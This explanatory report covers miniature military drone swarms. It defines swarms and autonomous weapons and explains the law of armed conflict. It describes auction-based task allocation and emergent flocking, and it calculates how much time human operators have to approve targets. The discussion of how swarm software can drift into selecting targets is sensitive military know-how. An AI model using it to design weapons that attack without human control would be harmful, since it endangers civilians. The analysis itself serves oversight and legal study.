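# Miniature drone swarms and the pressure to hand targeting decisions to AI

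## What a miniature drone swarm is

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another in flight and that people direct as a group. Armed forces want swarms partly to save manpower. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from The Economist, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preprogrammed path. A swarm would let one person direct many drones, but that person would have less attention for each. Speed and unreliable radio contact make supervision harder still, and the dispute about armed swarms is largely about how far software may take over the choice of targets.

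### Size

"Miniature" is not an official class of drone. The closest official class is the American "small" drone, which weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces that limit to US aviation law. The US military sorts its drones into five groups by takeoff weight, altitude and speed, and 55 pounds is the upper weight limit for Group 2. NATO divides its lightest class, Class I, into micro, mini and small. Such labels are used loosely. American policy on defending against "small" drones covers those of up to 1,320 pounds, and a NATO airworthiness text (2014) applies "light" to fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kg.

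This report concerns drones well towards the bottom of this range. Perdix, an American research drone of the 2010s, weighed about 290 grams. The quadcopters (drones with four rotors) that Ukraine sent against Russian air bases in June 2025 were the size of a medium pizza box and carried a little over 3 kg each. Many small attack drones are "one-way" weapons, which carry a warhead into the target and explode with it. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 is also a one-way weapon, and news reports of "swarms" often refer to it, but it is much larger, at 3.5 metres long with a warhead of 40 to 50 kg.

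### Swarms and what people mistake for them

Experts have no agreed definition of a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) proposed a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal together. Some of the specialists they consulted would accept a swarm of two, while others wanted at least 40. The robots don't have to be alike, since a swarm can combine aircraft with ground vehicles, or scouts with bombers. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of the British Army describes true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups", so in his sense the robots must both coordinate with each other and receive orders as a group.

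That rules out a large group of drones that each have their own pilot. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025, 117 quadcopters took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases and flew at long-range bombers. Deni Ellis Béchard reports in Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* that Ukrainian operators piloted them remotely. Any coordination came from the planners and pilots. Robert Tollast's 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, calls the raid "swarm-like", which seems about right.

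Drone light shows usually have less claim to be called swarms, although they look far more like them. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and an external computer commanded every one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put the drones' share of the decision-making at zero. Drones in such shows follow paths that a choreographer has fixed, and most need to be aware of their neighbours only to avoid collisions, if at all. They also acknowledge that, without knowing the algorithms, it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of machines that do not cooperate.

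Most of the confusion about swarms in war reporting comes from salvos of missiles, or of drones that behave like missiles. A launch crew programs the Shahed's route before firing, and the usual model cannot send information back or receive a new course. The more than 100 drones that Iran launched at Israel in June 2025 could not adjust to anything that happened on the way. Their strength lay in their numbers and low price, since a Shahed costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 and a missile of similar range can cost over $1 million. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, describes "swarm" as among the most overused words of the war because it is used for salvos like these.

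The boundary of what counts as a swarm is not perfectly sharp. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can divide up targets within a salvo, so that the first missile goes for the most important target and the next for the second most important. The Economist counts this as the simplest kind of swarming. There is also a good deal of middle ground between piloting and swarming, which RUSI's Tollast prefers to call "single operator, multi-platform". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo system of this kind, in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes over by hand for the last minutes of the mission. Whether this system is a swarm depends on how far the drones respond to one another in flight.

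### The functions that software can take over

The term "autonomous" is vague unless it specifies which tasks a machine performs without help. An armed drone has to fly, which means staying stable at the right height, and navigate from one place to another. In a swarm, it must also coordinate with the other drones by keeping its distance and taking a share of the work. Finding means searching camera or other sensor data for possible targets, selecting means deciding which of those objects to strike, and attacking means using force against the selected target. Engineers can automate any of these tasks and leave the rest to a person.

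The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, after a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. ICRC's *Expert Meeting*, the report of a meeting held in March 2016, calls selecting and attacking targets "critical functions". Autonomous navigation does not meet the 2026 definition, and neither does "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined. So a swarm could take off, cross a front line, and rearrange itself several times without help and still not be an autonomous weapon, as long as people chose its targets.

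They are critical because the user no longer knows exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the user does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. Once the user activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors register something that fits a target profile, a generalized description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. A navigation error will often result only in the loss of the drone, but a selection error directs force at a person or object that nobody picked out. The last human decision may have been to activate the weapon, some time earlier and some distance away.

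None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the ICRC's definition, because a footstep is enough to set it off. The line between finding and selecting is also less clear than it looks in the list above. If software examines a hundred objects and shows the operator one, it has already done much of the selecting, even if the operator must still press a button.

A weapon can swarm without autonomous targeting, or the reverse. Perdix drones coordinated but attacked nothing. The Spiderweb quadcopters had pilots, but when the signal lagged or failed, onboard software took over and steered for the weak points of a bomber, which its developers had trained it to recognize from images. Scientific American's account does not make clear whether the software selected the aircraft itself or locked on to one a pilot had already picked. Most of the worry about armed swarms concerns machines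 that would have both properties.

### The control link and jamming

The control link is the radio connection that carries an operator's commands to the drone and sends video and flight data back. Jamming means transmitting radio noise strong enough that the receiver can no longer make out the signal. An enemy can also jam the satellite signals that drones use to find their position, or "spoof" them by sending counterfeit signals that lead the drone astray. Links also fail without enemy interference. According to RUSI's Tollast, high-definition video from a small drone can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another drone or a ground station relays it.

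Signal jamming gives armed forces a reason to automate that is unrelated to reaction time. A drone that needs its pilot until impact is of little use once the link breaks, but the right onboard software can let it carry on. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), an account of trials with American and Australian forces, enemies have learned from the war in Ukraine to block the signals between drones and pilots, and swarms with AI can help to get round the problem.

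That is only partly convincing. A swarm depends less on the link to its operator, but its members still have to share information, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that wireless links between robots can also be jammed, spoofed or hacked. (Robots can also coordinate by watching each other, as fish in a school do.) Similar caution applies to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's claim that flight without GPS leaves its cargo drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. In the same announcement, the ministry credits secure communications, which an enemy can attack, with keeping the drones oriented. A broken link also limits human control, because a person who cannot reach a drone can neither approve its attack nor call it off.

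### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no special treaty on swarms, but its general rules on attacks apply to them as to other weapons. The duty of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target and cancelling the attack if it proves unlawful.

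All three call for judgements about particular circumstances, and in the ICRC's view people must make those judgements and cannot hand them to a machine process. Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon would therefore have to be sure beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active, would be lawful. The ICRC adds that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, group behaviour that arises from the interaction of many machines, which makes their effects harder to foresee.

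### From Perdix to the British trials

On 26 October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, from dispensers that normally hold decoy flares. The US Department of Defense announced the test the following January and called the group one of the largest micro-drone swarms in the world. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed the original aircraft, which had a wingspan of about 30 cm, and engineers at the institute's Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use from 2013. The drones survived ejection at Mach 0.6 (six tenths of the speed of sound). Every drone communicated with every other, and because the swarm had no leader, it could adjust when drones joined or dropped out.

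Perdix automated flying, navigating and coordinating, but its makers gave it no weapons. A human controller set objectives, and the drones worked out how to reach them. In Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, Kelsey Atherton wrote that the autonomy appeared to extend only to where the swarm flew, and judged Perdix a breakthrough for swarming but not for lethality. William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, stressed that humans would always be in the loop in the Defense Department's future networks.

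Ten years on, the British Army is testing a swarm of eight drones. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence, reported in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with the swarm and that more trials would follow into 2027. It listed the swarm's tasks as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. According to Forces News, a minister told Parliament that the project's first phase had ended in April 2026 and that the resulting test system was now in the field.

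The number of drones is a poor measure of progress from Perdix's 103 to the British swarm's eight. Blue Bear, one of the British contractors, had earlier flown a swarm of 20 with three operators, according to Janes, a defence publisher. The users and the tasks have changed. Perdix flew briefly on a test range while its developers watched, whereas ordinary operators are testing the British drones on the kind of job a unit in the field would need done.

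Miniature drone swarms are still experimental. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) describes a demonstration in Wales on 28 April in which each of eight quadcopters had its own safety pilot. Applied Intuition UK said the safety pilots were required for the day, but that it aims to have one operator control many drones, with people deciding on any use of lethal force. Its land systems lead also said there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm, but this is a developer's expectation, not a test result. The British Army plans to combine real drones with computer-generated ones in next year's joint experiment, to reach the size of swarm that a real battle might involve.

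### Swarms in combat

Most of the swarms on record in combat are small. The Economist's survey credits Israel with the first, in Gaza in 2021, though how those drones communicated is unclear. A Ukrainian system reportedly first used in combat in September 2025 consisted of one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and its maker has tested groups of up to 25. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that a Ukrainian unit short of people had linked five bomber drones to one pilot, which may or may not be a swarm in the strict sense.

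There are reports of larger swarms, but the evidence is weak. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones along a narrow stretch of front, but The Straits Times' reprint says only that swarms may have played a role. Several hundred pilots, each flying one drone, could have carried out the same strikes. Tollast, writing for RUSI in 2026, judged that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A larger swarm may have flown without either side reporting it. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even a few dozen drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks the drones use to share data are hard to extend to bigger groups.

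## How a swarm divides its work and reorganizes after losses

When nobody steers the individual drones, software has to keep them together without collisions, divide the work among them, and redivide it whenever a drone drops out. Roboticists have published methods for both, mostly with civilian uses in mind. The details matter for the dispute over armed swarms because they show which decisions the software makes in flight and which ones people make for it.

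### Three rules for flying together

The best-known method for keeping a group together comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each one, so he gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules. In order of priority, they are:

1. Avoid collisions with neighbours.
2. Match the neighbours' speed and heading.
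3. Stay close to the neighbours.

A boid responds only to neighbours within a certain radius, and most strongly to the closest. In an earlier version, each boid headed for the centre of the whole flock, so a scattered flock rushed to the middle all at once. Under the local rules, a flock can split to pass an obstacle because each boid only has to stay near some of the others. The flock also has no leader whose loss would stop the rest.

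The order of the rules also matters. Reynolds first averaged the three, which worked acceptably until a boid flew at a wall and two commands to turn in opposite directions cancelled out. He compared the problem to flying between skyscrapers above a grid of streets, where north and east may both be good choices but northeast is a bad one. His final version satisfies the most urgent rule first and uses any remaining acceleration for the others.

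A flock that follows only these rules wanders. To direct it, the animator gave all the boids a single destination and moved that point along the desired route. Each boid found its own path towards the point, so the animator could guide the flock without steering individual boids.

### One computer or many

A central computer can plan paths for the whole group together and radio them to the drones, but every drone then depends on that computer and on the link to it. In distributed coordination, each drone plans its own path using its own sensors and its neighbours' messages. No single failure stops the group, but the drones may have different information and so make conflicting choices.

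Onlookers can't always tell whether a swarm is centrally controlled or distributed. *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm* (2025) describes 24 tiny quadcopters crossing a laboratory about 12.5 metres long, past a ladder, a bicycle and two chairs. A motion-capture system tracked them, and a central computer calculated their paths and broadcast them because the drones' own hardware was too limited. According to the paper, drones could in principle share the calculation. The indoor and outdoor flights in *An Efficient Real-Time Planning Method for Swarm Robotics* (2025) also relied on a central planner. The drones took turns through narrow gaps and, where obstacles were sparse, reached 2 metres per second while staying at least 0.8 metres apart. Neither swarm would have coped with the loss of its central computer as a fully distributed swarm might.

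Some arrangements fall in between. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey, describes auctions in which one robot acts as auctioneer, collecting bids and assigning tasks, and others in which the robots settle the winner among themselves. Using an auctioneer is simpler, but losing that robot disrupts the auction.

### Dividing the work by auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a way to auction tasks without a central auctioneer. In the bidding phase, each vehicle calculates how well it could do the available tasks and claims the best one for which it can beat the highest bid it has on record. In the consensus phase, vehicles exchange records with those in radio range and keep the best bid for each task. A vehicle that has been outbid gives up the task and bids again. The simpler version gives each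 vehicle one task at a time, while the "bundle" version lets it build an ordered list of tasks.

Suppose three drones have to search three areas, and each bids its travel time in seconds. The shortest time wins. (The published algorithm looks for the highest bid, so software would score a shorter trip as a higher bid.)

| Drone | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 70 |
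| C | 80 | 60 | 30 |

Drone A takes area 1, B takes area 2 and C takes area 3. Each drone is the fastest to a different area, so their choices don't conflict, and all three arrive within 30 seconds.

If drone B is lost, area 2 no longer has a searcher, and the remaining bids for it are 50 seconds from A and 60 from C. If both drones claim the area, they exchange bids, and C's software withdraws its claim because A's time is shorter. Drone A then has areas 1 and 2 on its list and C keeps area 3, without any action by the operator.

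However, the margin is only ten seconds, so a headwind that added eleven seconds to A's trip would give area 2 to C instead. In practice the drones would also calculate new bids, because they have moved since the start and A may have to finish area 1 first. Even someone who understood the algorithm perfectly could fail to predict which drone would replace B, though for a search this hardly matters as long as one of them does.

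The survivors also need to detect that B is lost. If they infer it from radio silence, they may be wrong, since B's transmitter could have failed while B kept flying. A and B would then both search area 2 and waste some time. If the task were an attack, the same mistake could lead to two strikes when a person had planned one.

Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions about how the vehicles score tasks, the auction always produces a conflict-free assignment, and that there is a limit to how poor the assignment can be. They also show that the auction tolerates inconsistent information among vehicles and changes in the radio network. These are strong guarantees for a group without a leader, but they cover only how tasks are divided, not whether the tasks are wise or lawful.

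Newer research has mostly refined the method rather than replaced it. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still treats the bundle auction as the widely adopted baseline. The older method treats tasks as independent even when they lie next to each other, so the paper's version lets robots bid for clusters of nearby tasks. A robot can claim a free cluster, take over part of one, or contest a cluster that another robot holds.

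*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares several auctions for dividing tasks among robots with poor radio links. In its single-task auction, the robots transmit only the entries that have changed and pass on valid updates from others. A robot can also announce that it has released a task, but the message clears only the outdated claim it refers to, so a late announcement cannot erase a stronger bid by another robot. In the bundle version, a robot that loses one task also gives up every later task on its list, because it had calculated their value on the assumption that it would do the earlier one first. The loss of one drone can therefore lead to the reassignment of many tasks besides its own.

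### Flight experiments

Flying robots have to cope with wind, late messages and position readings that can be metres off. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes an outdoor test of 30 quadcopters following rules related to Reynolds's. The drones flew without pilots or a ground station directing them, and did not collide. They stayed at a single altitude within a square 200 to 260 metres across, flying at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The researchers called it the largest outdoor flock of its kind yet reported. Their earlier flock of 10 drones swung about a lot and could not exceed 4 metres per second.

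The walls and obstacles, however, were virtual. The drones' software stored them as GPS coordinates, so the drones did not have to detect them. The US Air Force helped fund the work, although Vásárhelyi and colleagues state that their drones have never had a military use.

Four years later a team led by Xin Zhou at Zhejiang University flew a smaller swarm among real obstacles. ScienceAlert describes 10 drones that took off in a Chinese bamboo forest and navigated on their own between branches and bushes and over uneven ground. Ohio State University's summary, *Watch a Swarm of Drones Autonomously Track a Human*, says the palm-sized drones mapped their surroundings with depth-sensing cameras and shared the data. If a drone's path was blocked, it could use its neighbours' data to plot another. The swarm could also follow a walking person, and if one drone lost sight of him, others could continue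 tracking him.

Communication seems to be more of a bottleneck than calculation. The planner in the bamboo forest worked out a path in a few milliseconds. Vásárhelyi and colleagues assumed in their simulations that messages from other drones arrived a second late, and they allowed for radio outages of about a second in the real flights. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, which is more than the roughly 5 metres that separated the closest pairs in the flights. Simulations of 100 drones flying at 32 metres per second averaged three or four collisions per run. These disappeared when the researchers cut the delay to less than a second, provided the radios had enough range.

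In these experiments, distributed groups of 10 to 30 drones flew together in fairly difficult surroundings. Nobody tried to jam their radios or shoot them down, so the results don't show that a swarm can reorganize under attack.

### Emergent behaviour

The 30 quadcopters showed a harmless form of the emergent behaviour that concerns the ICRC in armed swarms. They had no instruction to fly in circles, but in one flight at 8 metres per second they circled the arena almost continuously. In another, at 4 metres per second, they flew back and forth along its diagonal, alternately spreading out and bunching up. Both patterns came from 30 aircraft following the software's rules about distance, speed and walls in a square arena.

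Reynolds notes that his flock simulation is deterministic, so identical starting conditions produce an identical flight. He still had to run it to find out what the flock would do, and he complained that the boids "seem to have a mind of their own". Drones flying outdoors never meet exactly the same conditions twice, because gusts and lost messages differ from one flight to the next.

Testing a single drone can't show how a swarm will behave, because the swarm's pattern comes from interactions between drones. A lone quadcopter slows down and turns as it approaches a wall, but in a large flock the aircraft behind keep coming, and the ones in front may end up dangerously close together. Vásárhelyi and colleagues compare this to the pressure in a human crowd and treat it as an unsolved problem for very large groups. Interactions also matter in flocks of real birds. Reynolds cites research in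 which a turn spread through a flock three times as fast as the startle reaction of an individual bird would imply, apparently because birds see the wave of movement coming and time their own turn to meet it.

Designers' intuitions can fail in the same way. Vásárhelyi and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and breeds new ones from the best, to tune the 11 parameters of their model. The search produced a gentler repulsion between drones, acting over a longer distance, where one might expect sharp repulsion only at close range to prevent collisions best. Each search took 15,000 simulated flights and two to six days on a supercomputer.

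The best simulated run at 4 metres per second scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is ideal, but when the researchers ran the chosen settings 100 times with random disturbances, the average score was 0.81 and drones occasionally collided. They widened the spacing before flying real drones. They also warn that flocking models which are stable at one speed or group size may become unstable at another, so a successful test with 30 drones is only limited evidence of how 300 would behave.

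The British Army's plan to mix real and computer-generated drones is a sensible way to supply the missing numbers, but flocks have often looked more stable in simulation than in the air. Vásárhelyi and colleagues call this the "reality gap". Models that work under ideal conditions start to oscillate when there are delays, measurement errors and limits on acceleration.

Some of a swarm's behavior is predictable. The proof that an auction ends without conflicts applies to the whole group, whichever drone wins which task. Designers may be able to guarantee that a swarm stays within certain bounds even if they can't predict what it will do inside them.

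### When reassignment becomes a targeting decision

A person cannot direct each reassignment in a large swarm. A single loss can start a chain of reassignments, there may be too many for an operator to handle, and the radio link may be down when they happen. Requiring an operator to approve a drone's move to a new search area would also slow the search and add little judgement, since software can compare travel times well.

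A person can still decide what the swarm may attack, because the auction only settles which drone does which task on a given list. In the three-drone search, that list stays the same after B is lost. People can draw up such a list before launch, or change it in flight if the link holds, and let the software assign the tasks. Perdix may have worked somewhat like this. Vásárhelyi and colleagues concluded from the published video that the drones received a set of predefined targets, chose one collectively and then followed it individually, though they cautioned that no details of the control system were public.

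How much a person has decided depends on what the list contains. Suppose it contains three military vehicles that an officer has identified and approved for attack. If drone B is lost and A takes over B's target, the officer still chose that target. But on the travel times in the table, A arrives after 50 seconds at the earliest, where B would have taken 25, and a civilian car may have pulled up in the meantime. So a reassignment can weaken the grounds for the officer's approval even when the target stays the same.

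Now suppose that each entry is an area, with an instruction to attack any vehicle there that matches a target profile. The bids and the winner could be the same, but the drone that takes over area 2 selects targets inside it, and no person has picked out any of them. The reassignment determines which drone makes that selection, from what angle, with what sensor and how much later, so it might change which vehicle is attacked.

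The auction offers no safeguard here, because it uses the same arithmetic for a search area and a vehicle. Roboticists use the word "target" for any place a robot has to reach, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* does throughout its account of the bidding. If a scout's software adds a newly detected object to the task list and an armed drone wins the bidding for it, reconfiguration becomes target selection, unless a person approves the new entry before the attack. The same happens if the software moves an armed drone with permission to attack into an area nobody had authorized.

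Handing a target from one drone to another is a less obvious case. When a drone loses sight of the person it is following and a second drone takes over, the second drone's software has to identify the same person in its own camera view. In a bamboo forest test, a wrong match means the swarm follows the wrong researcher. An armed swarm that made the same error would attack someone no human had selected, even though a human had approved the original target and the software had only replaced one drone with another.

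## How much time a person has to decide

If a swarm's software can add targets to its own list, a person who must approve each target needs time to look at it. Defenders also need time to decide what to shoot at when a swarm is flying towards them, and General John Murray of US Army Futures Command doubted that they would have enough. In an interview for The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, he described small, lethal drones that communicate and stay in sync, and said that "there is no human who will be able to keep up with that".

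He may be right about some swarms, but the usual phrase for the problem, "beyond human reaction time", covers tasks of very different lengths. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. Working out whether an aircraft on a radar screen is hostile takes about ten seconds. If a swarm gives a person five seconds, they have plenty of time to press a button but not enough to work out whether an aircraft is hostile.

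### Reflexes and simple choices

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to give a known response to an expected signal. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average over 120 trials was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delay of the monitor and mouse. Detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest. The oldest group was only about 21 milliseconds slower than the youngest.

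Other large studies have reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment explains part of the spread. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* describes a test in which a machine stood in for the person, and the touchscreen setup alone added about 0.4 seconds. A badly designed console could therefore add a delay longer than the operator's own reaction time.

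People take longer when they have to choose between responses. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick published an experiment with ten lamps and ten telegraph keys, one under each finger. The task was to press the key that belonged to whichever lamp lit up. Reaction time rose with the number of lamps in use, but by less and less for each lamp added. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, give the modern form of Hick's law, for n equally likely options:

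T = a + b × log₂ n

Here T is the reaction time, a is the part that doesn't depend on the number of options, and b is the time added by each doubling of the options. Hick used n + 1 instead of n, to allow for the uncertainty about whether any lamp would light. In his experiment b was about 0.2 seconds. If a is also about 0.2 seconds, which is close to the simple reaction time that Woods and colleagues measured, two options take 0.4 seconds, four take 0.6 and eight take 0.8.

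Practice reduces b. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of practice cut b from 73 milliseconds to 23. In another experiment they cite, people who had done more than 75,000 trials responded almost as fast when there were 1,023 possible signals as when there were 31. Some choices are quick without much training. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, an experiment on eye movements, people took only about 40 milliseconds longer to look at one of two competing targets than to look at a single one. Choice reactions of this kind seldom last more than a second, however many options there are.

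A person judging 20 drones has to make 20 decisions, and their times add up. Setting n to 20 in Hick's law would not give the total, because n is the number of possible responses to one signal, not the number of drones. It would give about 1.1 seconds, roughly how long someone might take to find the right one of 20 buttons. Liu and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for complex tasks that involve a lot of decision making, and judging whether an object is a threat is such a task.

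### Identifying an object and judging it

In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants judged the threat posed by aircraft on a simulated radar screen. They checked five properties of each aircraft: origin, altitude, reply to a friend-or-foe signal, military electronic emissions and any sign of weapons. An aircraft with four or five threatening readings counted as hostile, and one with two or three counted as uncertain. The readings could change at any time, so participants had to keep rechecking aircraft they had already classified.

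Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) timed a similar task in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. Their volunteers clicked on a dot, read details such as speed, altitude and origin, and followed a decision tree to label the object hostile or non-hostile. In preliminary tests, each object took 9 to 15 seconds on average, a rate of 8 to 13 objects in two minutes.

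The main experiment gave people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per two-minute round. Their accuracy was close to that of a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each object and so has time for ten. The system labelled any leftover objects at random, so in the model each object after the tenth has a 50% chance of being labelled correctly.

Soldiers might do better or worse than this. The volunteers were members of the public who had done three practice rounds, and a trained crew with a good display would presumably be faster. But the researchers discarded the data of 10 of the 28 participants in the main experiment for completing less than 55% of their objects, so the accuracy results describe the quicker people. Even when followed correctly, the decision tree missed 13% of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 4.6% of the others as hostile.

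The volunteers' task also ended when they chose a label, and labeling something "hostile" does not establish that attacking it would be lawful. A person who also has to consider proportionality and precautions needs longer than the volunteers did, though the radar experiments did not measure how much longer.

Extra time helps an operator only if the footage shows enough detail to identify the target. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* describes experiments with video filmed from 15 metres up against the plain background of a sports pitch. Viewers had difficulty identifying people, including people they knew, and even judging their sex, age and race. An operator deciding whether a figure on the ground is a particular commander may be no surer after a minute than after ten seconds.

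### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds between detecting something and the last moment at which a decision about it can still take effect. For an approaching drone it is the usable distance divided by the closing speed:

time budget = (distance at detection − distance at which it is too late) ÷ closing speed

Closing speed is how fast the gap between the drones and their target shrinks, so the crew of a ship sailing towards the drones has less time to decide than people at a base on land.

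This example uses assumed numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Drones approach at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the defenders' weapons take effect as soon as someone decides to use them. The defenders detect the drones at 1,500 metres and have to stop them by 300 metres. The drones take 40 seconds to cover the 1,200 metres between those points, which is how long the defenders have to decide.

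If each judgment takes 8 seconds, slightly less than the fastest average Kaza and colleagues recorded, one person can judge five drones in the 40 seconds available. Judging twenty drones would take 160 seconds, four times as long as the person has.

Suppose the defenders notice the drones only at 400 metres. This is plausible if they rely on their own senses, and *Multispectral Detection of Commercial Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* predicts that human eyes and ears will play an important part in final detection. The usable distance is then 100 metres, which leaves about 3 seconds, not enough for even one judgment.

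Human reaction time makes little difference in either version. During a quarter-second reaction, a drone covers only 7.5 of the 1,200 metres available in the first version. Even an operator who reacted instantly could judge only five drones in that version, and none when detection comes at 400 metres.

Other assumptions matter much more. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the rest of the original case the same.

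| Change to the assumed case | Time budget | Drones one person can judge |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 s | 5 |
| A judgment takes 12 seconds | 40 s | 3 |
| The defence needs 10 seconds to take effect | 30 s | 3 |
| The drones fly at 60 metres per second | 20 s | 2 |
| Detection comes at 3,000 metres | 90 s | 11 |
| Detection comes at 400 metres | 3.3 s | 0 |

Doubling the detection distance more than doubles the time available to decide, because the last 300 metres are unusable in both cases. To judge all 20 drones, one person would need them to be detected at least 5,100 metres away. If they are detected less than 540 metres away, that person cannot finish judging even one.

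The number of drones matters mainly when they arrive together. If the same 20 came 8 seconds apart, one person could in principle judge them all, since each would have its own 40 seconds. More people would also help: four operators could judge five drones each in 40 seconds, provided they divided the drones perfectly and never needed a second look. The mathematical model in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) treats the defence itself similarly. It separates the delay before detection from the time the defenders then need to deal with the attackers, which depends partly on how many they can handle at once.

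### Time lost before the person sees anything

Sensors also use up some of the time available, though some use very little. *Early UAV Detection Using 5G NR LEO Downlinks for Passive ISAC* (2026) describes methods for detecting drones using signals from communications satellites. The fastest took about a second on average to raise an alert, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an exhaustive search. At the assumed speed of 30 metres per second, a drone would cover about 30 metres before the faster alert.

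Others are slower than any operator. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes a radio scan that checks whether a controller is really linked to a drone. The full scan took 82.9 seconds on average and a shortened one took 28.9. In the assumed case, the full scan would take twice the time available, and the shortened one would leave 11 seconds, enough for one judgment. Much of the delay came from the test equipment. The full scan was meant to listen for only 24 seconds and the shortened one for 8, and the rest of the time went on tasks such as starting up, retuning and handling files. A purpose-built system could probably be faster.

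*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated the whole response to a single intruder approaching a coastal site. With no human delay, about 12 seconds passed between the first sensor reading and the order to intercept. It took roughly 11 of those seconds for the combined radar and radio readings to give a possible target, which a camera then had to confirm.

The researchers then delayed the human approval. The interception went ahead in every run when approval came 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat, but in none when it came after 20 seconds, because the software no longer classified the threat as valid.

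The threat stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds because the camera could see the intruder for around 8.5 seconds and the software accepted each confirmation for another 10. At an assumed 8 seconds per judgment, a person would have time for two judgments.

The intruder's speed only partly determines that limit. The designers chose the 10-second expiry, and a longer one would have given the supervisor more time to decide, though on older evidence. Borghoff and colleagues recommend considering the expected decision time when setting the expiry. Because a script played the supervisor, their result shows how long a person would have had to decide, but not how long a person would have taken or whether they would have decided well.

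### One decision for many drones

Group approval is a single human decision that authorizes attacks on several targets or by several drones. In the assumed case, an operator might spend 8 seconds deciding that all 20 incoming drones belong to one hostile group, leaving 32 seconds to spare. Because the operator makes only one decision regardless of the number of drones, the same 8 seconds would be enough for 200.

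The operator gives up checking each drone separately. If all 20 come from the same direction at the same speed, that is good evidence about the group but weaker evidence about any one drone, since a friendly drone on its way home could be flying among them. The operator could use the spare 32 seconds to check four drones individually. If those four are picked at random and one of the 20 doesn't belong, the chance of finding it is one in five. Software could improve those odds by flagging the drones that look least like the others, but the operator would then be relying on it to detect the right differences.

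Kaza and colleagues tested a version of this division of labour in a second experiment, which involved labelling objects and no weapons. In each round, the software processed readings from 30 objects, referred those where human judgment was expected to help most to a person, and labelled the rest itself. It rarely referred more than nine. Under the researchers' scoring, the team's mistakes received a lower penalty than when the software always referred seven objects, chosen without using the readings. A few human judgments can therefore be useful if the software selects carefully which objects to refer.

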